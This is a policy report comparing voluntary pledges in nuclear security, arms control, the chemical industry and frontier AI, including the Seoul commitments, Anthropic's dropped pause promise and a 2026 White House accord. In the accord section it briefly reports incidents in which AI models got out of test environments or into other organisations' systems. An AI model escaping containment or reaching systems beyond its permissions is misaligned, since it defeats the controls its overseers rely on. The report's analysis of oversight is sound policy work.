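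The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *2016 Nuclear Security Summit Progress Report* describes a more modest proposal, in which countries would have said what they were doing to protect their military nuclear material. Several countries refused to sign, though the United States and Britain published their own descriptions. A gift basket, as a voluntary joint pledge, could not cover governments that preferred to say nothing, and some of those governments had the most important material.

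The summits also did not produce a binding standard for how well a site should be guarded. The amended convention requires governments to have national rules on nuclear security but does not specify how strict those rules should be, and it has no inspectors. Belgium took part in the summits from the start but moved to put armed guards at its nuclear sites only after the November 2015 terrorist attacks in Paris, according to Tobey.

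Russia, which holds more of this material than any other country, did not attend the 2016 summit. It had said in late 2014 that it would not help prepare the meeting because it doubted the "added value". Russian officials also complained that the organisers suppressed dissent and interfered in the work of the IAEA. Loukianova thinks the dispute over Ukraine better explains Russia's absence. Most American help with security inside Russia ended at about the same time.

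At the summit in The Hague, governments declared that Obama's four-year goal had been met, at least for civilian material. Two years later, Brookings concluded that the process had fallen short of that goal.

### After 2016

By the end, many participants were tired of summits. In 2010, 38 of the 47 countries sent a head of state or government. In 2016, 35 of 52 did, according to Kile in *International cooperation to enhance nuclear security*. Belgium's sherpa, who prepared four summits for four different Belgian leaders, said that enthusiasm inevitably fades.

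The leaders left action plans for five bodies: the UN, the IAEA, Interpol, a US–Russian initiative that runs exercises against nuclear terrorism, and a partnership of donor countries. Tobey counted 137 commitments in the plans. The leaders asked the IAEA, for example, to hold regular meetings of ministers, and Interpol to share more information about smugglers. Gill writes that small groups of countries had drafted more ambitious versions, which the sherpas then negotiated down to familiar points the countries already agreed on.

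Some of this work went ahead. By mid-2018 the US–Russian initiative had held more than ten exercises and workshops, and Interpol was training police to find smuggled material. But the initiative suspended its activities after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The practice of arriving with pledges also lapsed. American diplomats tried to carry it over to the IAEA's ministerial meeting in December 2016, but largely failed. Holgate says the countries that had been most active at the summits argued about money, military material and disarmament, and she does not blame the larger membership.

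About 40 countries also set up a Nuclear Security Contact Group, which keeps the sherpas in touch and is open to states that never attended a summit. Canada led it first, then Jordan. The group has preserved useful working relationships, but it doesn't bring together national leaders who need something to announce. Holgate wrote in 2018 that working-level officials "often seem to have forgotten about the pledges their leaders made".

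The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington group that works on weapons of mass destruction, has published an index of national nuclear security since 2012. The index showed improvement slowing between 2014 and 2016, while the summits were still running, and the 2020 edition reported a further slowdown. In 2023, for the first time, it found conditions getting worse in dozens of countries, and it called those with the greatest responsibility "derelict in their duty". The index relies on public information about laws, stocks and political conditions, so it cannot measure how alert guards are. Its trend fits the view that leaders' attention made a difference, but relations between the nuclear powers also worsened in those years.

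### Did the summits cause the results?

A sceptic would say the pledges only repackaged existing plans. Even Egel (2016), who admires the summits, asks in *The Nuclear Security Summits* whether their method works mainly for "low-hanging fruit". The fulfilment rates cannot settle the matter, because governments chose what to pledge.

If deadlines caused action, stalled projects should have started moving before a summit, completions should have clustered around the meetings, and participants should have done more than similar countries that did not take part. None of these sources estimates the effect statistically, but their material allows some rough checks.

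Tobey writes that many reactor conversions, removals and security upgrades were already planned before the first summit but lacked final approval, mostly for bureaucratic reasons. The successive summit deadlines pushed them through. Gary Samore, who managed the summits in Obama's first term, told him that their main value was as an "action forcing event", because leaders wanted achievements to display. Samore had an interest in saying so, but Tobey had less of one, since he had worked on these programmes under George W. Bush and gives earlier presidents much of the credit. His account supports the sceptics' claim that the plans predated the summits, but contradicts their claim that the pledges only repeated existing plans.

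Kutchesfahani and colleagues list 14 countries that became free of HEU between December 2010 and August 2017. Nine had attended summits, and three of those (Ukraine, Mexico and Argentina) became HEU-free in the month of a summit. Random timing would produce fewer than one such case among the nine on average. None of the five countries that had not attended finished in a summit month. These numbers are very small, and a government might have timed its last shipment to suit a summit without doing the work any sooner.

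The five countries that gave up their highly enriched uranium (HEU) without attending a summit were Austria, Ghana, Jamaica, Serbia and Uzbekistan. Their example suggests that much of the effort came from outside the summits. The United States had run a programme to remove HEU from other countries since 2004.

Before April 2010, 18 of the 53 eventual summit participants had ratified the amendment to the physical protection convention. By 2018, 30 of the remaining 35 (86%) had done so. Of the roughly 90 other members of the original convention, 52 (nearly 60%) ratified in the same period. The gap is consistent with pressure from the summits, but participants were already about twice as likely to ratify before the summits began, probably because more of them had nuclear material to protect. The summits may also have influenced non-participants, in which case the comparison understates the summits'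 effect.

From 1992 to 2009, about one country a year gave up its last weapons-usable material. From 2010 to 2015 the rate was only a little higher, with eight countries doing so in six years. Reactor conversions slowed, according to Tobey, from 18 in the five years before 2009 to nine in the five years after, although more reactors closed and some of those left were technically harder to convert. American spending on nuclear security abroad also fell, and weeks before the final summit Obama proposed cutting it by another 24%.

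On this evidence, the summits probably brought forward decisions that governments were already close to making, and did much less to start expensive new work. Even a short delay can matter. If Ukraine had taken two more years to give up its uranium, the last shipment would have been due in the spring when Russia took Crimea.

### The tactical nuclear withdrawals of 1991–92

Unilateral pledges have achieved far larger cuts than these. On 27 September 1991, a month after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range ground-launched missiles. It would also take tactical nuclear weapons off its surface ships and attack submarines. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same but did not wait for an agreement. Mikhail Gorbachev responded with similar promises on 5 October, and Boris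 Yeltsin extended them in January 1992.

By May 1992 all the Soviet tactical warheads from the other former republics were back in Russia. In July Bush reported that the American withdrawal was complete. The United States gave up about 2,000 ground-launched warheads, and Russia later said it had cut its tactical arsenal by three-quarters. The START treaty on long-range weapons, by comparison, took nine years to negotiate and another three to enter into force.

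The two governments moved quickly because each wanted most of these cuts anyway. Washington feared that a collapsing Soviet Union would lose control of its warheads, and short-range missiles in Germany had little purpose after reunification. Moscow needed to get its weapons out of republics that were becoming independent. As with nuclear security, neither side had much to gain by letting the other act alone.

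But the promises included no inventory and no inspections. Outside estimates of the Soviet tactical stockpile in 1991 run from about 13,000 warheads to more than 21,000, so a cut of three-quarters could have left from about 3,000 to more than 5,000. Recent estimates of Russia's stock are mostly between 1,000 and 2,000. The US State Department says Russia has not kept all its promises, particularly on ground-launched weapons. Russia denies this, and neither government can demand to see the other's warheads.

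The pledges were also easy to reverse. In 2023 Russia announced that it was stationing tactical nuclear weapons in Belarus, and the US Congress ordered a new nuclear cruise missile for submarines. Neither country had to withdraw from a treaty to do this. Ukraine's pledge was easier to check and harder to undo, because the uranium had gone to another country.

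## Safety pledges by companies

At the Nuclear Security Summits, governments pledged to secure material that they owned or regulated. The most capable AI models belong to private companies, so governments have had to ask the companies for pledges. Seven American developers made a first set of pledges to the White House in July 2023. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several continents made a second set to the British and South Korean governments.

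### How a company's pledge differs from a state's

A company can usually rewrite a pledge whenever its managers choose and post the new policy on the day it takes effect. A state that leaves the NPT must give three months' notice and explain why. States also abandon political promises, but a company has investors who want growth, and it may change owners.

A company that signs a safety pledge may have competitors that have promised nothing. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, did not sign at Seoul. Unlike a country that guards its uranium better, a company that delays a model for three months of safety work may lose customers to a competitor that does not. This puts the companies in a situation close to a prisoner's dilemma.

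A government may also be unable to check whether a company is keeping a voluntary pledge. The pledge gives officials no right to enter a laboratory, so they see only what the company decides to show them. Four developers agreed at Bletchley Park in 2023 to let Britain test models before release, but three had reportedly not done so by late April 2024, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

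Company pledges have one advantage over pledges by sovereign states, which is that a government can legislate for companies on its territory, and the companies know this. A legislature may later turn a pledge into law. Existing law against deceiving customers may also apply to a company that lies about its safety practices.

Companies also face less formal pressure to keep their pledges. A broken promise can damage a company's reputation, and large customers can write safety terms into their contracts. Employees can protest or leave. Jan Leike, who led a safety team at OpenAI, resigned days before the Seoul summit and complained in public that safety had come second to products. Insurers could charge careless developers more, but in late 2025 several American insurers instead asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies.

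### What the companies signed at Seoul

The AGORA archive of AI policy documents reproduces the Seoul text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The text's eight numbered clauses cover only frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced existing ones.

Under clause I, a company assesses the risks of a model before releasing it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. Clause II requires the company to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced. The company must explain how it chose the thresholds and give examples, and it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed one. Clause III requires the company to describe the safeguards that will keep risk below the thresholds.

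Clause IV covers what happens if the safeguards are not good enough. Each company must set out in advance what it will do when a model reaches a risk threshold, and continue only if it judges that the remaining risk is below that threshold. "In the extreme", the companies promise not to develop or deploy the model at all. This is the most demanding promise in the document, because a company that keeps it could lose its place in the market.

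The remaining clauses support these four. Companies promise to keep improving their methods (V) and to assign staff and money to the work (VI). They also promise to publish how they are carrying out the commitments, except where publication would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit (VII). Finally, they promise to explain what part, if any, governments and other outsiders play in assessing their models (VIII). Each company had to publish a safety framework setting all this out by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

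The text leaves the important choices to the companies. One developer could set its threshold at a model that gives a novice some help in making a pathogen, and another at a model that guides the novice through the whole process of making one. Both would satisfy clause II. The introduction also allows a company's approach to "evolve", as long as the company publishes the change and the reasons for it.

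### Who published a framework

Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to 20. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, keeps a list of the results in its *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The table combines that list with the frameworks' publication dates.

| Result | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI |
| Published between the summit and the deadline | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver |
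| Published in full after the deadline | Nvidia, xAI |
| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung |
| Nothing published | 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

Nine of the original 16 companies met the deadline, and xAI had a draft. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund from the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports that the number of companies with a framework later rose to 12 and had not changed by early 2026.

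The three frameworks that existed before Seoul were not a result of the pledge, but Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta and Microsoft all published theirs in the first ten days of February 2025. This is better evidence that a summit deadline prompted action than anything in the nuclear security record, where many of the projects were already under way. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) had argued a month earlier, in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, that holding summits regularly was turning discussion into firm commitments.

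The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, graded the 16 companies after the deadline and found that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. Meta was among the ten, even though it had published on time. Six companies got an F, and Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-.

### What the frameworks contain

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the 12 published safety frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a study for SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk. They used 65 weighted criteria, taken mostly from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 51%.

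The reviewers acknowledge that the benchmark is strict, since those industries had decades to develop their methods. They scored what the documents promise, and a company may do more or less than it writes down.

The findings on wording do not depend on the benchmark. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Thresholds often relied on unmeasurable words such as "severe", although under the Seoul text it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Most companies also wrote that they "may consider" drastic steps such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate". Many of the documents meant to carry out clause IV thus made its firm promise optional.

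Clause II also required companies to explain how they chose their thresholds. Anthropic, the highest scorer in both reviews, had not done so, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). Anthropic shared its list of worrying biological and chemical capabilities only with selected organisations. It has a good reason to keep this list private, but that does not explain why it left out how it chose its thresholds.

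Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without clear justification. Several measured the risk of their models against what competitors had already released, which could let standards fall across the industry while every company claims to add little risk.

### The White House pledges of 2023

The earlier promises to the White House covered eight subjects, including testing models for dangerous capabilities, protecting them from theft and publishing safety reports. Eight more companies joined in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided these promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched each company's public documents up to the end of 2024 for evidence that it had met them.

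The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies did worst on securing model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. A thief would need these files to copy the model. The average score in this area was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

A score of zero may mean only that a company published nothing. Theft of its model weights would hurt the company itself, so it has strong reason to protect them, but it also has some reason to keep its methods private. Some of the 11 companies also mostly did not develop their own models. The low score is therefore weak evidence that companies were careless, and better evidence that the pledge was flawed, because the White House set up no way to monitor compliance.

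The study also cannot show how much the promises changed what companies did. Companies did not report in 2023 what they had changed because of their promise, and Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories do so. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, and they might have taken many of the same steps without the promise.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

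Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) pointed out that Google had promised the White House such reports for major new models. A Google manager said the release was "experimental" and that the company had already run safety tests. TIME reported that Google had by then made the model available to all its users.

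The first report came 22 days after the release and had only a short section on safety. On 28 April, 34 days after the release, Google added 17 pages of test results, which mentioned outside testers but did not name them. Google later told TIME that one of them was Britain's AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, which had received the model only after the release.

In an open letter published by the campaign group PauseAI in August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of violating the Seoul commitments (Nolan 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Google replied that it was keeping its commitments.

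The text supports the parliamentarians on one point. Clause VIII requires a company to explain how governments take part in assessing its models, and Google did so only months later, under pressure. The text is less clear about the delay. Companies promised to "publicly report" what their models can do but set no deadline, so a report five weeks late arguably satisfies the wording. Such a report was still of little use to anyone who wanted to know the risks before hundreds of millions of people had access to the model.

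At least one company did worse than Google. TIME noted that xAI had still published no safety report for Grok 4, released that July, and that OpenAI took 22 days to publish one for its Deep Research tool. The pledge contained no penalties, so no government penalised any of these companies under it. Publicity seemed to have some effect, since Google disclosed more each time a journalist or politician complained.

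### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic wrote the first of these frameworks, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy committed Anthropic to stronger protection against misuse and theft if a model became capable enough to, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. If Anthropic could not put the protection in place in time, it would pause development. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the commitment to pause.

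Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. First, its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. The models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that it was high. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models exist by the time such studies finish. Second, governments had been slow to act. Third, some of the safeguards needed for more capable models might be impossible for one company alone. RAND, an American research institute, considers the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

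Competition was behind these reasons. An executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Williams and Freund report that the company also argued its old policy discouraged it from admitting that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

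Anthropic kept its existing protections but moved more demanding ones, such as security against theft by states, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It also promised a public report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and a list of safety goals that it said were not "hard commitments". Outside experts must review the reports only in certain circumstances.

Critics answered that the old promise had been valuable because it was meant to hold when it became hard to keep. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi wrote that Anthropic was replacing firm barriers to release with arguments that it finds reasonable itself. Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without adding any transparency. They also thought that governments would have learned more about the danger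 from an actual pause than from any report.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, replied in a personal essay, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy. He admitted that readers could easily have thought the company was binding itself. The 2023 policy had an escape clause that covered only an extreme emergency, but the second version also let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

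The clause helps defend Anthropic against the charge of breaking its word, but it makes the old pledge less impressive. Some readers had taken the pledge as a firm limit, when Anthropic could relax it because of what another company did. Williams and Freund eventually sided with Anthropic, because they thought it better to be honest about constraints than to leave in place a promise the company would not follow. That is a reasonable judgement of the company, but the episode is discouraging for a government deciding how much to rely on such pledges, because this one lasted 29 months and Anthropic withdrew it before it had ever required a pause.

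The policy's protections against biological and chemical misuse survived. Anthropic had introduced them in May 2025, at what it calls reasonable cost, and credits the old policy with making it do so. The pledge seems to have worked where compliance was affordable and failed where it might have lost the company its position. Downs and colleagues would expect this of a deep commitment without enforcement.

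Anthropic had also signed clause IV at Seoul. It is hard to say whether the new policy breaches that clause, because the introduction to the Seoul commitments allows approaches to evolve and Anthropic published its reasons. No court or committee is responsible for deciding. By 26 May 2026 the company had issued three more versions of the policy, according to its own list.

### The White House accord of September 2026

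On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (OpenAI sent its president). Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed incidents in which their models got out of test environments or into other organisations' systems.

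The companies promise four layers of control:

- internal monitoring of models during training and use, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks and unintended hacking
- an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems

These terms address weaknesses in company practice. Seven of the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues reviewed had scored zero on internal audit. But the accord is weaker than the Seoul text in two respects, because it sets no risk threshold and includes no promise to stop if safeguards fail. None of the four layers requires a company to publish its auditors' findings.

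The accord also has no legal force. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Its text allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

Auditing may be the accord's weakest point. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not name a common auditor or a testing method. An AI company can choose its own auditor and help decide what the auditor looks for. A financial auditor, by contrast, checks accounts against published standards and can lose a licence for doing it badly. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) calls the arrangement a giant loophole. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments and would profit from stricter rules, but the accord's text does contain the gap she describes.

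The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards. On 4 October 2026, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. The force is to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, or by around the beginning of February 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

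AI pledges are too recent to measure their long-term effect, but economists and management scholars have studied a similar programme, Responsible Care, for decades. American chemical manufacturers launched it in 1988 in response to a 1984 leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, that killed thousands of people. It set out principles and codes on pollution, safety and dealing with neighbours. The trade association required its members to take part, but for more than a decade it did not require independent audits of whether they followed the codes.

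King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with other chemical companies. They used the toxic emissions that American plants must report to the federal government, covering more than 3,000 plants from 1987 to 1996, and adjusted for each plant's size and type of business. Members had tended to be dirtier than others in their line of business, and they improved more slowly than non-members after the programme began.

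That comparison does not show whether the programme made members worse or attracted companies that would have done badly anyway. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) tried to separate the two explanations using data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001, giving more weight to more poisonous chemicals. It used an instrumental variable, something that affects whether a company joins but should not otherwise affect its plants' pollution. It estimated that membership raised a plant's pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing roughly four years of progress.

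The size of that estimate depends on the instrument used, and it is surprising that a pledge to pollute less would increase pollution. Members may have relied on the programme's reputation instead of spending on cleaner equipment, or regulators and neighbours may have watched them less closely. Neither study supports the claim that the pledge reduced pollution.

The same two economists found a better result for accidents in a second 2013 paper, *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*. They estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69%. Neighbours bear most of the harm from routine emissions, but an explosion destroys the owner's equipment and stops production, so the trade association's codes may have helped companies do what was already in their interest.

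If AI pledges work in the same way, they should do most to prevent failures that embarrass the developer or cost it money, and least to prevent harm that falls mainly on outsiders. A pandemic started with the help of a model would be an extreme example of such harm. The comparison is imperfect, because such a disaster might also ruin the developer, and six rival laboratories can watch one another more easily than hundreds of chemical companies could. The chemical companies' trade association later required its members to be certified by outside auditors.

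### A step towards law or a substitute for it

Supporters of pledges see them as trial versions of later laws. Companies try out a practice, regulators learn what is feasible, and a legislature then makes it compulsory for everyone. Velasco and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI built on the summit commitments. Anthropic claims that voluntary frameworks, including its own, helped to shape laws in California, New York and the EU. Others argue that pledges reduce the pressure on legislators. Wang and colleagues warn that a pledge can create the illusion of significant action when a company has changed nothing.

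The European case supports the first view on the content of the rules, but not on the decision to legislate. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and negotiators reached a deal on it in December 2023, five months before Seoul. The act imposes legal duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. The code, published in July 2025, gives them one way to comply. A company that signs it must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets specified criteria, and must not go ahead with a model whose risks it finds unacceptable. The second requirement closely resembles clause IV of the Seoul text, but it is backed by a regulator. From August 2026, the Commission can impose fines under the act of up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

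The law also applies to companies that ignored the pledge. Mistral published no framework after Seoul but signed the EU code, so it must give the AI Office one for any model that counts as a systemic risk. Meta published a framework but refused to sign the code, so it has to satisfy the act in some other way. Each company still defines for itself what risk is acceptable, which was the weakest feature of the Seoul text, but its definition is now subject to the AI Office's scrutiny.

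California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues caution that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, $1 million is 0.005% of that revenue, while the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million. New York's RAISE Act, which has similar requirements, takes effect in January 2027.

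SB 53 makes a company's safety promises enforceable but lets the company decide what to promise. A developer can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It can also keep its more ambitious promises outside the framework. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties, and the pledge to pause was in a different document.

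An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have gone further by barring the release of any model with an unreasonable risk of causing catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it in the summer of 2024, within months of making a similar promise at Seoul, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected that it covered only the largest models, regardless of how they were used, so the pledges were not the reason for the veto. But companies may still resist a law that would hold them to their voluntary promises, and the law that passed a year later mainly required what the leading companies already did.

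The federal government is the best current example of the substitute view. Trump presented the September accord as self-policing while resisting new safety rules. He had already ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court. Because he opposed new safety rules before the accord existed, the accord may not have delayed any. If the court challenges succeeded, American developers would face few domestic rules on catastrophic risk beyond their own promises, and the main legal check on them would come from the EU.

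## Sharing monitoring data between states

A company's safety pledge is hard to trust because outsiders see only what the company chooses to show them. Rival states have the same problem with each other's promises. States have partly solved it for nuclear tests by recording the same tremors and sharing the records with everyone.

### Shared measurements and separate judgements

In shared monitoring, several states receive the same measurements and each draws its own conclusion. With IAEA safeguards, by contrast, other governments mainly see the agency's conclusions.

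The main example of shared monitoring is the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The treaty's organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, collects data from stations around the world and offers them to every state that has signed. CTBTO analysts report when and where something shook the ground, and can screen out events that look natural, such as very deep earthquakes. But under the treaty, member states judge whether an event was a nuclear test.

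A small country without spy satellites can use the CTBTO's shared data to check a great power's accusation for itself. But two governments can look at the same data and disagree, and the CTBTO cannot settle the dispute.

### The Geneva experts of 1958

In July 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out whether they could detect secret nuclear tests. Scoville, in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an account released by the CIA, describes the meeting as in effect one between the Soviet Union and the West. The scientists agreed that tests in the air and the sea were fairly easy to detect. Underground tests were harder, and the only one they had records of was Rainier, an American explosion of 1.7 kilotons. (A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tonnes of TNT.)

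*Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) describes the bargaining over the size of a monitoring network. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 posts. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of events the size of a one-kiloton explosion or larger would take about 650 stations. The British offered a compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land and ten ships, which they expected to identify 90% of events of five kilotons or more. Both sides agreed to recommend it, and President Eisenhower offered to negotiate a halt to testing on the basis of the experts' report.

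The experts had not settled who would run the posts. At the time, seismologists told explosions from earthquakes by the first movement of the ground. An explosion pushes outwards, so the ground at every distant station first moves up, while an earthquake makes it first move down at some of them. Western experts did not want to rely on stations run by the country under suspicion, because an operator could reverse a few wires and make an explosion look like an earthquake. The Soviet Union worried about espionage. In February 1959 its negotiator objected to international staff even at posts in India, Sweden and Mexico, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *Deadlock at Geneva*. The two sides also disagreed about whether a suspicious event should automatically lead to an inspection or whether any member could veto it.

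The technical agreement then began to break down. The American seismologist Carl Romney told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. Another American scientist, Albert Latter, calculated that decoupling, which means setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity, could weaken the bomb's seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. The 1963 test ban left out underground explosions, partly because governments thought they could not monitor them. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests.

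Romney's estimate was far too high. By the early 1970s, seismologists knew that the number of such earthquakes was close to zero. Nobody built the British network, but Richards and Zavales think it would have been about ten times better than what the United States wanted in 1963. They have the benefit of hindsight, since seismologists learned much of this from explosions that a full ban would have prevented. A cautious government in 1959 had little way of knowing that Romney's estimate was too high.

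### Twenty years of trial exchanges

A 1973 meeting of experts also produced no monitoring system. Console (2025), in *The GSE Story*, recalls that two young Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded that occasional meetings would never produce one. They wanted a permanent group with a mandate from governments. In July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up such a group, the Group of Scientific Experts (GSE). Console, an Italian seismologist, was a member.

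The group divided its data into two levels. Level I was a short list of numbers for each signal, such as its arrival time and strength. Level II was the full recording, which stations sent only on request because it was far larger. All participants could see all the data. In the first small trials, in 1978, analysts measured the recordings by eye and sent the numbers by telex over lines that weather services already used. Three large trials followed.

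| Trial | What the participants exchanged | Where they analysed it |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Mainly Level I data | Experimental data centres |
| 1991 | Level I data and full recordings | Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and near Washington |
| 1995–2000 | Continuous data, later also from other kinds of sensor | One prototype centre near Washington |

Moscow and Washington each had a centre, so neither superpower had to rely on the other's analysis. Experts from 32 countries, including the Soviet Union, the United States, China, India, Pakistan and Iran, had presented national research to the group, according to a report to the Conference on Disarmament on preparations for the 1991 trial. More than 50 countries took part in the last trial. Most of the signals came from natural earthquakes, so governments could practise without revealing anything about their weapons.

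The group did not bring about the treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union kept testing through the 1980s while their scientists exchanged data, and formal negotiations began only in January 1994. But the negotiations took less than three years, and the seismic part of the monitoring system was already running as a trial when they ended. Ringdal (1996), the group's former scientific secretary, wrote that seismic monitoring was the best developed of the four planned methods, largely because of the group's work. He was hardly a neutral judge, but the transition from the trial supports his view, since the CTBTO took over the prototype centre's software and many of the group's members went on to work for the organisation or for national delegations to it.

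### The network and North Korea's tests

The monitoring network will have 337 facilities when complete, and 307 of them are certified, according to the CTBTO (2026). It uses four kinds of sensor.

| Sensor | Planned facilities | What it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 170 stations | Waves in the ground |
| Infrasound | 60 stations | Very low sound in the air |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 stations | Sound in the oceans |
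| Radionuclide | 80 stations and 16 laboratories | Radioactive particles and gases |

Fifty of the seismic stations send data to Vienna continuously. The other 120 record continuously too, but send data only when the centre requests a particular period. Seismic waves reach near stations before distant ones, so analysts can work out from the arrival times where and when an event happened. They combine the signals into daily bulletins. Each of the 187 signatories can receive the bulletins and the raw data, usually through a national data centre. The network handles about 36 gigabytes a day, more than 10,000 times as much as the group exchanged in 1991.

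The treaty is still not in force, but its signatories pay for the network through a preparatory commission, so the stations run anyway. They detected all six of North Korea's declared tests, from 2006 to 2017, including the first, which was smaller than a kiloton and took place when much of the network was still unbuilt. About two weeks after that test, a station in northern Canada picked up traces of radioactive xenon consistent with a release from the test site. The xenon was important evidence because seismic waves can reveal an explosion but cannot prove that it was nuclear.

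North Korea announced its tests and wanted the world to notice, so detecting them is weak evidence of how well the network would catch a government that hid one. The Cold War provides better evidence. In 1968 Norway and the United States agreed to build NORSAR, a large group of seismic instruments in south-eastern Norway. PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, writes that when researchers later compared its recordings with American and Soviet test records, "NORSAR had them all". That is very unlikely to include the smallest explosions, but it suggests that sizeable tests were much harder to hide than the negotiators of 1959 feared.

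### The alleged Chinese test of 2020

The CTBTO says its network can detect nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, roughly 3% of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. In early 2026 the United States accused China of a test that would have been below that limit.

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, an American under secretary of state, said that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. According to *Nuclear Weapons Test Monitor Finds No Evidence for US Claim*, he added that "China has used decoupling" to hide its activities. China denied testing. The CTBTO (2026) replied the same day that it had detected no event consistent with a nuclear weapon test at the alleged time.

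Eleven days later another American official, Christopher Yeaw, said that a station in Kazakhstan, about 720 km from China's test site at Lop Nur, had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75. According to WBHM's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, he saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion. The CTBTO then confirmed that its network had detected two very small events 12 seconds apart. Their estimated locations are about 60 km apart, though such estimates can be far off when signals are weak. The organisation said it could not assess the cause with confidence from these data alone.

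The CTBTO's two statements are compatible. Nothing in the recordings identified a nuclear test, but they were too weak to rule one out.

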